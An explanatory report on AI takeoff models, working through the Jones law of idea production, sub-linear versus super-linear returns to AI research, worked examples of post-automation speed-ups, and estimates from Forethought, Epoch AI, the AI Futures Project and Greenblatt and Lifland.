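# Diminishing Returns to Research in AI Takeoff Models: How Progress Can Speed Up Sharply Without Going to Infinity

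## What do sub-linear, linear and super-linear research returns mean?

AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems take over the research that improves AI, which may greatly speed up AI progress. Part of that progress comes from more and better chips. The rest comes from software, meaning training methods, model designs, data and code that get the same result with less computing power. Models of takeoff concentrate on software because developers can set an improved AI system to work on its successor almost immediately. Better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out.

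In this loop, AI systems do research that improves their software. The same chips can then run more copies of those systems, or more capable ones, and this larger workforce finds further improvements. Some of this already happens. Chan and colleagues cite figures from the AI company Anthropic, which reports that AI systems' share of the code it approves rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

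In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work could design still better machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a point Good left out, that the explosion may never come if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Whether it comes depends on how much harder, which economists of innovation describe with an equation.

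### The Jones law

The economist Charles Jones wrote the equation down in 1995 to describe productivity in a whole economy. Economists have since applied it to single technologies such as computer hardware, crops and medicines, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, recount. For AI software it reads:

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

A is software progress, measured by how much less computing power the same result needs. If A goes from 1 to 2, the same result takes half as many chips. E is research effort, the combined input of human researchers, AI researchers and computing power for experiments. The left-hand side is the growth rate of A, or its percentage increase per year. The two exponents determine the kind of growth that results, and the constant θ (theta) affects only its speed.

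The exponent λ (lambda) sets the duplication penalty. Suppose a friend helps someone look for lost keys in a house. Two people search faster than one, but usually not twice as fast, because they both look behind the sofa and get in each other's way. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of searchers makes the search 2^0.8 times as fast, or about 1.74 times. At λ = 1 there would be no penalty, and at λ = 0 the friend's help wouldn't speed up the search at all. Economists call this penalty the "stepping on toes" effect.

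Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, illustrates idea difficulty, β (beta), with a fishing analogy. Someone who fishes a deep pond and never throws anything back catches the fish near the surface first. The wait between catches then grows from minutes to hours to days, even though the person fishes as well as before. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A divides the growth rate that a given effort can produce by 2^0.5, about 1.41. AI research has already made some of its easy discoveries, and they can't be made again. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, mentions two: removing duplicated text from web-scraped training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

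(In principle β could be negative, which would mean that each discovery makes the next one easier. The takeoff models take it to be positive.)

Under this law, if a research team's size is fixed (constant E), A^β rises linearly over time, so with β = 0.5 software progress eventually grows with the square of time. Progress has no ceiling, but its growth rate keeps falling towards zero. To hold the growth rate steady, the team has to keep growing.

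### Returns to research

How fast the team must grow follows from the same equation. Suppose A and E both grow at constant percentage rates, g_A and g_E. The left-hand side is then constant, so the right-hand side must be constant too, which means that the drag from harder ideas exactly cancels the push from added effort:

β · g_A = λ · g_E, and so g_A / g_E = λ / β

The returns to research, r, are the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If research effort grows by 10% a year and software efficiency by 16%, r is 1.6. Equivalently, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles in the long run when research effort doubles once. Returns are sub-linear when r is below one, linear when it equals one and super-linear when it is above one.

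λ measures the immediate effect of doubling research effort, while r measures the long-run effect. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, a lab that permanently doubles its research effort immediately progresses 1.74 times as fast. But it also works through the easier ideas sooner, so its growth rate gradually returns to the path it was on. By then, A is about three times as high as it would otherwise have been (2^r = 2^1.6 ≈ 3.03).

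Dividing one growth rate by the other is also the simplest way to estimate r from historical data. Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method and recommend it only for rough estimates, because inputs and outputs seldom grow at steady rates for long. Published central estimates of r for software fall on both sides of one, so it is unclear whether the true value is above or below one.

### What changes when AI does the research

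While people do all the research, A has no direct effect on E. Better software does not hire anyone. Full automation of AI research, the point at which AI can do every research task that human AI researchers do, changes this. If an AI system that does the work of one researcher now needs half the computing power it used to need, the same chips run two of it. On a fixed stock of chips, research effort is then proportional to software efficiency, E = c·A, with the constant c standing for the amount of computing power. This is the set-up in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, and Chan and colleagues use it as well. Substituting c·A for E in the Jones law gives:

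(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

The growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β), and this exponent is positive exactly when r is greater than one.

With r above one, every doubling of A raises the growth rate, so the next doubling takes less time. The doubling times shrink by the same factor at each step, so they add up to a finite total, and A passes every level before a definite date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. With r equal to one, the growth rate stays constant and A grows exponentially. With r below one, each doubling takes longer than the last. A still grows without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

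The table illustrates the difference, assuming that the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation takes twelve months, λ stays at 0.8 and only β varies.

| r | β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.5 | 9.7 months | 1.8 months | 4.7 years | 5.2 years |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years | 20 years |
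| 0.8 | 1.0 | 13.8 months | 42 months | 20 years | 101 years |

In the row with r = 1.6, the curve reaches infinity after about 5.3 years, barely a month after the millionfold gain. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), doubts that anyone working on the subject takes this literally. Something outside the equation must take over before that date. Chan and colleagues add that r must eventually drop below one because software will run into computational and physical limits, though nobody knows how far off those are.

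In the row with r = 0.8, software efficiency grows with the fifth power of time, without ever stopping or approaching a ceiling. Epoch AI calls decelerating progress "fizzle" and accelerating progress "foom", terms it borrows from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. "Fizzle" is slightly misleading here, because progress accelerates in absolute terms. The first doubling adds one unit of A in a year, while the tenth adds 512 units in three and a half years, nearly 150 times as much per month. Thorstad distinguishes this absolute growth, measured in units, from relative growth, measured in percentages. The three regimes are defined by relative growth, which slows down when r = 0.8.

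Papers use the term "intelligence explosion" in different ways. In the strict sense, a software intelligence explosion is progress that keeps accelerating through better software alone, with the stock of chips fixed. In a model built on the Jones law with constant exponents, that condition is equivalent to a finite-time singularity, though the two differ under other equations. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" more loosely, to mean years of advances squeezed into months or less, which doesn't require progress to become infinite.

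In this report, r always means λ/β, but Ord uses r for the whole exponent on A in the automated law, dA/dt = k·A^r. In the notation used here, that exponent is 1 + λ − β. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, Ord's r is 1.3 and the ratio λ/β is 1.6. Both numbers cross one when λ equals β, so either shows which regime applies, but their values usually differ. Cunningham and colleagues instead use the elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A, meaning the percentage change in dA/dt that follows from a 1% change in A. With the automated loop included, that elasticity is the same as Ord's exponent.

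The derivation assumes that AI does all the research and that research consists of thinking. Epoch AI points out the second assumption. Experiments probably matter a good deal to software progress, and if better software does not make them much cheaper to run, E grows more slowly than A and the model makes a singularity look more likely than it is.

### Three meanings of "diminishing returns"

"Diminishing returns to AI research" can mean that λ is below one, so a second team working alongside the first adds less than the first did. It can also mean that β is above zero, so the same team gets a smaller percentage gain next year than it got this year. Or it can mean that r, which depends on how λ and β compare, is below one. Of these three conditions, only r below one makes progress slow down in the fully automated model.

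With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5 again, returns diminish in both of those senses, because researchers duplicate each other's work and ideas get harder to find. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips supply twice the research effort, which multiplies the growth rate by 1.74 after accounting for duplication. The remaining ideas are harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 1.41. The growth rate therefore ends up 1.23 times what it was. Each further doubling multiplies it by 1.23 again, as long as the exponents stay the same.

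Much of the sceptical case in the literature is evidence about β. Thorstad lists falling research productivity among five reasons to doubt that machine intelligence will explode. US regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s and less than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. In semiconductors, research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. These figures show clearly enough that β is above zero in those fields, but not that r is below one. The semiconductor case suggests that r is above one. If chips kept doubling every two years, they doubled about twenty-one times over that period, while an eighteen-fold increase in research effort is only about four doublings, which puts r near five.

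Thorstad also argues that such increases in labour and capital cannot go on for ever. That seems right for human research, since populations and budgets do not keep doubling on demand. The argument is weaker against the automated loop, where A supplies the research effort and whether progress can keep accelerating depends on how λ compares with β. Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of software, including AI, also find progress too weak to sustain acceleration when research labour is fixed. In terms of the Jones law, this means that β is above zero, but it does not determine r.

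None of this is a reason to believe that r is above one for AI. Thorstad asks for evidence that fast growth would continue across many orders of magnitude, and arguments about the definition of diminishing returns don't provide it.

"Diminishing returns" can also mean something stronger than any of the three meanings. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) describes an AI system that can improve itself an infinite number of times, with each generation gaining half as much as the one before. Gains of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of its original intelligence never add up to more than that original amount, so the system never gets beyond twice where it started. The Jones law has no such ceiling at any value of r, so a person who expects AI to level off is rejecting the equation, or at least its constant exponents, and not just choosing a low r.

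### The problem of units

Informal debates about takeoff often focus on whether each extra unit of intelligence makes the next one easier or harder to reach. We can't answer that until someone defines a unit. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets out Good's argument in numbered premises and acknowledges what they assume: that intelligence exists, that it can be compared between systems, and, as a simplification, that some measure assigns a value to every system. Thorstad grants most of this for the sake of argument but objects to claims such as a thirty-three-million-fold rise in machine intelligence over fifty years, and asks which notion of intelligence could make such a figure both true and useful.

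Even if people agreed on which AI systems are more capable than others, research could show increasing returns on one reasonable scale of capability and diminishing returns on another. Ord illustrates this with chess. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly over the years in Elo points, the standard rating for players. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which a fixed gain in points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by a fixed factor. It is therefore equally correct to say that the same programs have improved exponentially, as measured by those odds.

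Whether returns count as sub-linear, linear or super-linear also depends on the measure chosen. Suppose software efficiency doubles every year, which is the linear case, r = 1. If we define intelligence as the number of doublings so far, it rises by one point a year. The step from 10 to 11 is a 10% gain and the step from 100 to 101 is a 1% gain, so the same process now has a falling growth rate instead of a constant one. The date of a singularity depends less on the measure. As Ord notes, if A passes every finite level by a certain date, so does its logarithm. But a singularity in one measure may not appear in another if only the second has a maximum. For example, the average time a system runs between mistakes can go to infinity while its share of correct answers only reaches 100%.

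Changing the scale can also change r without changing the regime. If a lab publishes the square of A instead of A, it will calculate an r of 3.2 from the same history that would have given 1.6. Its automated research does not accelerate any faster as a result, because a doubling on the squared scale adds only 41% to the number of AI researchers its chips can run. Tadepalli states the general rule that the technology level "has no natural units", so the data cannot determine β by itself, or λ separately from the other exponents. The data can determine the combination λη/β, where η (eta) is the percentage by which AI research input per unit of computing power rises when the technology level rises by 1%.

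This is why takeoff models measure efficiency. If A measures how efficiently one can run an AI researcher, then η is one by construction, λη/β reduces to λ/β, and the threshold is r = 1. Tadepalli counts the resulting workforce in researcher-equivalents, the number of human researchers whose output the AI systems could match. When the right scale is less obvious, Erdil and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, using whichever version of the measure (the raw series, its logarithm or its exponential) one would expect to eventually grow exponentially when research inputs do.

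The available data often measure something other than how efficiently AI systems run. Epoch AI warns that its estimates of r for computer vision concern training efficiency, and those for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) concern how much experience a system needs, so r = 1 is a less meaningful threshold for both. Chan and colleagues explain that running systems more efficiently gives proportionally more researchers, whereas training them more efficiently gives more capable systems. Treating a doubling of training efficiency as equivalent to twice as many researchers takes an extra assumption, which they describe as potentially questionable.

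Measuring research effort by headcount treats quality as if it were quantity. Tadepalli points out that the standard model implies some number of first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models, and finds this implausible. This objection can be used to argue that an explosion is more likely or less likely than the standard model implies. Chan and colleagues infer that if no crowd of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one, then gains in capability add more to research than a headcount shows, and the true r is higher than the models suppose. Ord similarly describes the efficiency model as a "labour explosion" that sets something like a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also choose to work on making themselves more intelligent. In Tadepalli's own model, by contrast, more copies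 of a system that cannot do certain research tasks eventually add little, and efficiency gains that look sufficient for an explosion on the standard count fall short when capability does not keep up.

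## How can progress speed up many times over when each advance is harder than the last?

When r is below one, progress after full automation slows with each doubling of software efficiency. But it may start at many times today's pace, depending on how much research effort AI adds when it takes over the work.

Suppose a lab adds a huge AI workforce. In the Jones law, its research effort E rises at once, and so does its growth rate, because the difficulty of the remaining ideas depends on A, which has not yet changed. Similarly, ten new boats on Thorstad's pond would find the fish at the same depth as the one old boat did. The catch would rise immediately, and fish would become scarce only as the boats caught them. Ten boats would empty the shallow water sooner than one would, but only by catching the fish there sooner.

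Erdil and colleagues solve the Jones law exactly and find that A^β rises in proportion to the total research done, after allowing for duplication. Difficulty therefore depends on all the research done so far, and a new workforce, however large, adds little to that total on its first day. Tadepalli finds that each 1% increase in cumulative research changes the growth rate by (r − 1)%, which is a fall of 0.3% when r = 0.7.

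### The equation for the slowdown

On a fixed stock of chips, the growth rate of A (call it g) is a constant times A^(λ−β), as Chan and colleagues write it. Because λ equals r·β, the exponent is −β(1−r), which is negative when r is below one. A 1% rise in A therefore lowers g by β(1−r) percent. Since A itself rises at the rate g, this gives:

dg/dt = −β(1−r) · g²

Dividing both sides by −g² shows that 1/g rises by β(1−r) every year, whatever the value of g. If g0 is the growth rate just after automation and t is the number of years since, then:

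g(t) = g0 / (1 + β(1−r)·g0·t)

Adding up this growth over time gives the logarithm of total progress:

ln(A(t)/A(0)) = ln(1 + β(1−r)·g0·t) / (β(1−r))

The doubling time of software at any moment is about 0.69/g, so it also lengthens by a fixed amount every year. A bigger jump at the start shortens the first doubling time but doesn't change how much the doubling time lengthens each year.

These formulas assume that research consists only of thinking. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) drops that assumption. In its model, research effort is L^α · C^(1−α), where L is AI research labour, C is experiment compute and α is the weight on labour. With C fixed, only L grows along with A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(αλ−β). Both formulas still hold if we replace r with the loop gain, which is α·r here. Forethought expresses this result in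 terms of doubling times, with each doubling of A taking 2^(β−αλ) times as long as the one before.

### A ten-fold jump, year by year

Suppose software efficiency now triples every year, which is a growth rate of 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3). Suppose also that full automation multiplies this rate by ten, so g0 is 11.0. Ten is only an illustration, but it is close to Forethought's median guess of eight. Let β be 1 and r be 0.7, which makes λ 0.7 as well.

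With these values, the first doubling of A takes 26 days. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.3), or 0.81, so the next one takes 23% longer.

| Time since automation | Doubling time | Pace, relative to today | Total gain in efficiency | Years of progress in the year just ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 days | 10 | 1 | – |
| 1 year | 3.3 months | 2.3 | 129-fold | 4.4 |
| 2 years | 5.7 months | 1.3 | 860-fold | 1.7 |
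| 3 years | 8.2 months | 0.9 | 2,860-fold | 1.1 |
| 4 years | 10.7 months | 0.7 | 6,900-fold | 0.8 |

(The doubling times in the table are those implied by the growth rate at that moment. The first actual doubling takes a little longer than 23 days because the pace is already falling.)

Progress is fastest early on. The pace halves in under four months, but by then the lab has already made 2.1 years of progress. By the end of the first year it has made 4.4 years of progress, and the same chips can run 129 times as many AI researchers as at the start.

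The jump in research effort alone accounts for roughly half of that first year's progress. If the lab never used its improved software for research, effort would stay at its new level while difficulty kept rising. The same formula with r set to zero then gives 2.3 years of progress in the first year and 0.6 in the second. The rest comes from the feedback loop. When r is below one, the loop can't keep progress accelerating, but it offsets part of the slowdown from rising difficulty, so the spurt is larger and lasts longer.

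Total progress grows logarithmically, so a larger initial jump in speed increases the spurt less than proportionally. A five-fold jump gives 3.0 years of progress in the first year, and a twenty-fold jump gives 6.2. A ten-fold jump takes two years to give the same 6.2, because the formula depends on g0 and t only through their product. Forethought notes the same property in its simulations, where doubling the initial speed makes everything happen twice as fast.

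"Years of progress" here means years of software progress. Forethought's headline results are in years of overall AI progress, which includes progress from more chips. Forethought assumes that software has recently supplied half of overall progress, so three years of progress in its sense is six years of software progress. By Forethought's measure, the first year of the worked example contains only 2.2 years of progress, because the number of chips doesn't grow. People comparing takeoff forecasts often confuse the two measures, and a factor of two is large when the numbers in dispute are between two and ten.

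### Why the pace falls below today's

In the example, the pace returns to today's level after 2.7 years and then keeps falling, even though the lab has a vastly larger research workforce than it had before automation.

Today's pace of progress depends on growing inputs. With r = 0.7, software efficiency can triple every year only if research effort grows 4.8-fold every year, since 4.8^0.7 is 3. AI companies have been increasing research effort by rapidly hiring researchers and buying chips. In the example, the chip supply stops growing on the day of automation, and from then on only better software adds research effort. When efficiency triples, effort also triples, which is less than the 4.8-fold increase needed to keep up the pace. At any growth rate, better software supplies only 70% of the growth in effort (measured in doublings) that a steady pace would require.

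The ten-fold jump outweighs this shortfall for a while. Growth falls back to its old rate only after A has risen by a factor of 10^(1/0.3), or about 2,150, which would have taken seven years at the old rate. If the old trend had somehow continued, it would have caught up with the automated lab after eleven years. This comparison favors the old trend, because eleven more years of tripling would take about a thirty-million-fold increase in research effort.

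Few people expect the stock of chips to stop growing. If it keeps growing, the pace of software progress settles at a steady level instead of falling towards zero. Davidson's quick best guess in *Speed-up calculator* is that this level is 3.3 times today's pace. The example holds chips fixed to show what software can do by itself.

### What r leaves open

Debates about takeoff tend to treat r as the number that settles everything. It settles whether the growth rate rises or falls. The speed of the fall depends on β(1−r), so two fields of research with the same r can have quite different spurts. With r at 0.7 and a ten-fold jump in every row:

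| β | λ | First year | Second year | Third year | Pace back to today's after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 5.9 years of progress | 2.9 | 2.0 | 5.5 years |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 2.7 years |
| 1.4 | 0.98 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 2.0 years |

Two fields with different values of r can also follow the same path. A field with r = 0.4 and β = 0.5 has a β(1−r) of 0.3, the same as the worked example, where r = 0.7, so the two follow the same path year for year. Someone who knew only the values of r would expect the field in the worked example to do much better.

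The table holds the jump in pace at ten-fold, and its ranking reverses if we instead hold the increase in research effort fixed. With λ at 0.7, a ten-fold jump in pace takes about 27 times as much effort. The same 27-fold increase raises the pace only 3.2-fold with λ at 0.35, but 25-fold with λ at 0.98. The first year then brings 2.5 years of progress at β = 0.5 and 5.5 at β = 1.4. At a given r, a high β means that parallel work is effective and ideas get harder quickly, so a burst of effort speeds up research a lot at first, but the pace then falls fast. Anyone estimating a spurt therefore needs to say whether they are starting from a guess about how much faster research will go or about how many AI researchers there will be.

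Past trends provide little evidence about which row of the table AI software is in. If research effort has been growing 4.8-fold a year while software efficiency has tripled annually, the ratio of their growth rates gives r = 0.7. That record fits λ = 0.35 with β = 0.5 and λ = 0.98 with β = 1.4 equally well. A break in the trend would distinguish the two cases. If a lab suddenly doubled its research effort, its pace of progress would rise by 27% in the first case and by 97% in the second.

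Erdil and colleagues show that estimating all the parameters of the Jones law requires knowing A on at least four dates, along with the path of research effort between them, even if the data contain no noise. Noisy data require more. They also find that real measures of research effort often fail a much easier test, because a model that includes them fits no better than one that assumes effort has no effect (λ = 0). Forethought acknowledges this limitation. It draws the loop gain and λα, the immediate payoff from more AI labour, from separate ranges, then sets β to whatever value makes the two consistent. It argues that the growth-rate ratio is the best evidence available, so β should be the parameter that adjusts. That seems reasonable for a rough calculation, but it means that the estimate of how quickly a spurt fades depends mainly on a guess about λα, which Forethought puts between 0.15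 and 0.6.

### A near miss in the AI Futures Model

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) is much more complex than the one-equation worked example. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI takeoff. The model simulates progress in three stages. In the first, AI systems take over coding, which lets a company run experiments faster. In the second, they acquire "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. That stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researcher's taste and makes human researchers obsolete. The third stage runs from there to superintelligence. The number of chips grows throughout, and the compute available for experiments limits what extra coding can achieve.

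Ideas get harder to find in this model too. After full automation, whether each doubling of the research speed-up comes faster than the last depends mostly on whether research taste improves quickly enough to compensate. In the median case it does not, and if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings get faster instead.

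The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt looked at a run of the model that barely misses a software intelligence explosion. In the year after full automation, the run has a little over two years of progress, and the speed-up that AI gives to software research rises from 24-fold to 270-fold.

Research can go between 24 and 270 times as fast and still produce only two years of progress in a year, because the two figures have different baselines. The research speed-up is how much faster AI researchers work than human researchers would on the same problems at the same time. Years of progress are measured against what human researchers achieved in the past, when the problems were easier.

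The ten-fold example behaves in the same way. After its first year, A has risen 129-fold and, because β is 1, the remaining ideas are 129 times as hard. A human team of the original size would now progress at 1/129 of its old pace. The AI workforce progresses 300 times as fast as that team would, up from ten times as fast a year earlier. Its pace has therefore fallen by about three-quarters, from 10 times today's pace to 2.3 times (300 divided by 129), even though its advantage over people has grown thirty-fold.

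The AI Futures Project made this mistake in its earlier model for *AI 2027*, which assumed that a permanent doubling of research speed would make software efficiency grow twice as fast permanently. The group says it had not realised it was assuming this. Correcting the mistake and lowering its estimates of how much early AI systems help moved its forecast date for superhuman coding about two years later.

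Another reason a 24-fold speed-up does not start the year at 24 times today's pace is that, by the time AI can do all the research, weaker systems have been speeding it up for years and have already found many of the easier ideas. The worked example leaves out this period by having AI take over in a single step. Forethought's model makes the same simplification. To correct for it, Greenblatt counted only the speed-up relative to the AI systems of eight months earlier. With this change and his own guesses for the other parameters, he estimated about 2.5 years of progress in the first year.

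In the near-miss run, two years of progress in one is still enough to take AI from full automation to matching or beating top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in a bit less than a year.

Greenblatt suspects that the model modestly understates the effect. In the model, once coding is automated, the number and thinking speed of AI researchers hardly matter, and further gains have to come from better taste. But a company with a vast and fast AI workforce would presumably benefit from it beyond coding, for instance by having many systems examine each experiment before using computing power to run it. The company could also shift to kinds of research that need a lot of thought and few experiments. The model leaves this option out, which is one reason Eli Lifland, one of its developers, expects a faster takeoff than the simulations show. It is hard to say how much this would add.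 If researchers acquire taste mainly by seeing how experiments turn out, extra thinking time will also have diminishing returns.

Training time can slow this speed-up. The first doubling in the worked example takes 26 days, but a company often has to train a new model before it can benefit from better training methods. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project started simulating training runs explicitly, which made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Forethought tested a similar change by letting its simulated company spend some of its software gains on shorter training runs, and its results barely changed. The disagreement matters less when r is below one, because the first burst of progress does not depend on the loop. Even if the company put no improved system into use for a year, the ten-fold jump in effort alone would still produce 2.3 years of progress.

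## How large is the first jump when AI takes over AI research?

The worked example assumed a ten-fold jump. To estimate the real figure, forecasters have to work out what an AI company gains when it hands its research over to AI, and how much of that gain it can use without adding chips.

The company gains more researchers, because once it has trained a system it can run many copies. The copies think faster than people do. They can also all be equally good, whereas a human team has a few outstanding members and many ordinary ones. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, picture 200,000 AI researchers, each as good as the best humans and 50 times as fast. (The 50 includes a factor of three for working around the clock.)

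### Speed and headcount

Speeding up researchers helps more than adding researchers because the duplication penalty, λ, applies only to work that researchers do at the same time. In the search for the lost keys, one person moving twice as fast doesn't duplicate anyone's work and finds the keys in half the time. A fast researcher can also use the result of each step to choose the next one. Doubling speed therefore doubles research labour, while doubling headcount multiplies it by 2^λ.

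In a comment on *Slow corporations*, Greenblatt sets λ at 0.4, about the harshest penalty he has heard of. At that value, having 50 times as many workers helps only about as much as a five-fold increase in speed. To match a 50-fold increase in speed, a company would need nearly 18,000 times as many workers.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that even this formula overstates the value of extra researchers, because it sets no limit on how much they can speed up research. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, since they have to find, build and test improvements in sequence. The limit may start higher for AI researchers than for people. New copies need no training and can share code and experiment logs, so Trammell expects there could be a large one-time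 jump in how many can usefully work together. But copies of one system tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem to see when extra agents stop helping.

The benefit of faster thinking is also limited, because it doesn't make experiments run faster. Forethought accounts for this by setting the weight on labour, α, to 0.5, and it sets λ to 0.6. Thirty times as many researchers then make software progress 30^0.3, or 2.8, times as fast. Researchers who think thirty times as fast make it 30^0.5, or 5.5, times as fast. Together, these give a 15-fold speed-up. If the company instead ran 900 times as many researchers at human speed, the same formula would give only a 7.7-fold speed-up.

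### What past hiring can tell us

Greenblatt expects full automation to speed up progress a great deal even if returns are too low for runaway growth, for two main reasons. First, adding a huge amount of research labour produces a one-off speed-up, before any further feedback. Second, extra chips become more useful. Today they allow more experiments and larger training runs, and after automation they will also run more and better AI researchers. This second benefit builds up over years, for as long as the company keeps adding chips.

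AI companies have roughly tripled their staff each year, yet progress hasn't jumped ten-fold. Greenblatt argues that this hiring has helped much less than it appears, because good candidates are getting scarcer and new employees take time to settle in. He therefore counts a tripling as only a doubling of staff at equal quality. After the duplication penalty, that has about the same effect as making the existing employees 1.3 times as fast. Meanwhile, computing power for research and training has grown about four-fold a year.

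If labour and computing power have equal weight, these figures imply that labour supplied only about a sixth of the recent growth in research effort. That share is small because labour has grown slowly, and more labour could still be very useful. At the current growth rate of 1.3-fold a year, hiring would take fifteen years to match the fifty-fold increase in speed from automation. No company has tried anything close to that increase, so past growth is weak evidence about its effect.

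### The slow corporations

Since nobody can observe a lab with far more labour than today's, Greenblatt and Lifland ask what would happen to a lab with far less. They compare three imaginary companies. (The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia.)

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
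| Their quality | All at today's median | Today's mix, after rapid hiring | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

The companies have the same total amount of computing and differ only in labour. SlowCorp's week represents a calendar year of work by people who think 50 times as slowly as real researchers, and AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent a calendar year of work by AI systems that think 50 times as fast.

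Greenblatt, the post's main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves, so its progress would be at least ten times as fast. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp multiplies working speed by fifty again and increases headcount by more than the first step did. He therefore expects progress to speed up at least ten-fold again, with a best guess of about 20-fold. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would make much slower progress than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp hardly faster, has to explain why extra labour stops helping at roughly the amount today's labs have.

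Diminishing returns alone don't explain it, because with constant exponents, doubling labour has the same proportional effect in a small lab as in a large one. With Forethought's values for α and λ, NormalCorp is 11 times as fast as SlowCorp, and AutomatedCorp is 23 times as fast as NormalCorp, before allowing for quality. Both figures are close to Greenblatt's guesses.

The inference weakens if the exponents fall as labour grows. Greenblatt and Lifland allow for this in headcount, so they give SlowCorp five times fewer workers than NormalCorp but AutomatedCorp fifty times more. This is roughly like letting λ drop from 0.7 to 0.3. They don't allow for it in speed. If α were 0.25 for increases beyond today's level of labour, AutomatedCorp would be 4.8 times as fast as NormalCorp instead of 23 times.

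Such a drop is plausible because AI companies may have about as much labour as their chips can use. They would then be like a farm with enough water, which would grow far less wheat if it lost nearly all of that water but hardly any more if it had a hundred times as much. Greenblatt and Lifland are sceptical, because the computing power available for research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025 with no sign that labour and chips work well together only in a narrow range of proportions. A commenter replies that the limit on progress may be the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models, which did not grow in the same way because the models grew too.

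Another commenter objects that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher, a ratio today's research methods were not designed for. A company that had always had so few people would have automated more of its experiments and learned to train models in a day. SlowCorp would do badly partly because the change is so sudden, and that part of its poor performance isn't evidence about the value of labour. This objection seems right, and it makes the ten-fold guess less reliable. AutomatedCorp would also have to change its methods, but it would have plenty of labour to do so.

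Greenblatt and Lifland's most general reply is to imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than humans. The aliens could run the same thought experiment and worry that extra labour would stop helping just above their own level. They would be wrong, because human labs already operate well above that level. Without evidence about where the limit is, humans have no better reason than the aliens to think they are close to it. The argument is sound as a starting point, but any direct evidence that experiments already hold researchers back should override it.

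Even a 20-fold jump can fade quickly. Greenblatt thinks such a jump would yield less than three years of overall AI progress in the following year only if returns were surprisingly bad. The worked example, with r at 0.7, yields slightly more than that, 3.1 years of progress from software alone. Lowering r to 0.4 while keeping β at 1 reduces this to 2.0 years.

### Forethought's estimate

In their Forethought paper, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden define full automation as AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems thinking 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in labour. The size of the jump depends on this definition. It would be small if they chose a system barely better than people, while if they chose one that adds a millionfold more labour, much of the acceleration would have happened before their starting point. They then collect estimates of how much faster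 the 900-fold increase would make software progress.

| Method | Speed-up in software progress |
|---|---|
| Ask AI researchers for the total | 10-fold |
| Ask them about each source of gain and combine the answers | 28-fold |
| Ask them how much having less computing power each would slow them down | 21-fold |
| *AI 2027*'s analysis of specific gains | 5-fold for a superhuman coder, 417-fold for a superhuman AI researcher |
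| Simple economic model (α = 0.5, λ = 0.6) | 15-fold |

The first two rows come from interviews with just five people, described in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* When asked directly, they expected overall AI progress to become 2 to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden double this to get a figure for software, assuming that software supplies half of overall progress. The interviewees' answers were nearly three times as high when they considered each source of gain separately.

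The economic model's estimate depends heavily on α, rising from a 4-fold speed-up at α = 0.25 to 45-fold at α = 0.7. The two systems from *AI 2027* show how much quality might add, since the coder has weaker research taste than the researcher. Davidson and Houlden place their own system closer to the coder.

They settle on a median of 8 and a range from 2 to 32, with every doubling within the range equally likely, so a quarter of the probability is below 4 and a quarter is above 16. The median is lower than most of the estimates in the table because they chose to be cautious, partly to allow for gains that earlier AI systems will already have made.

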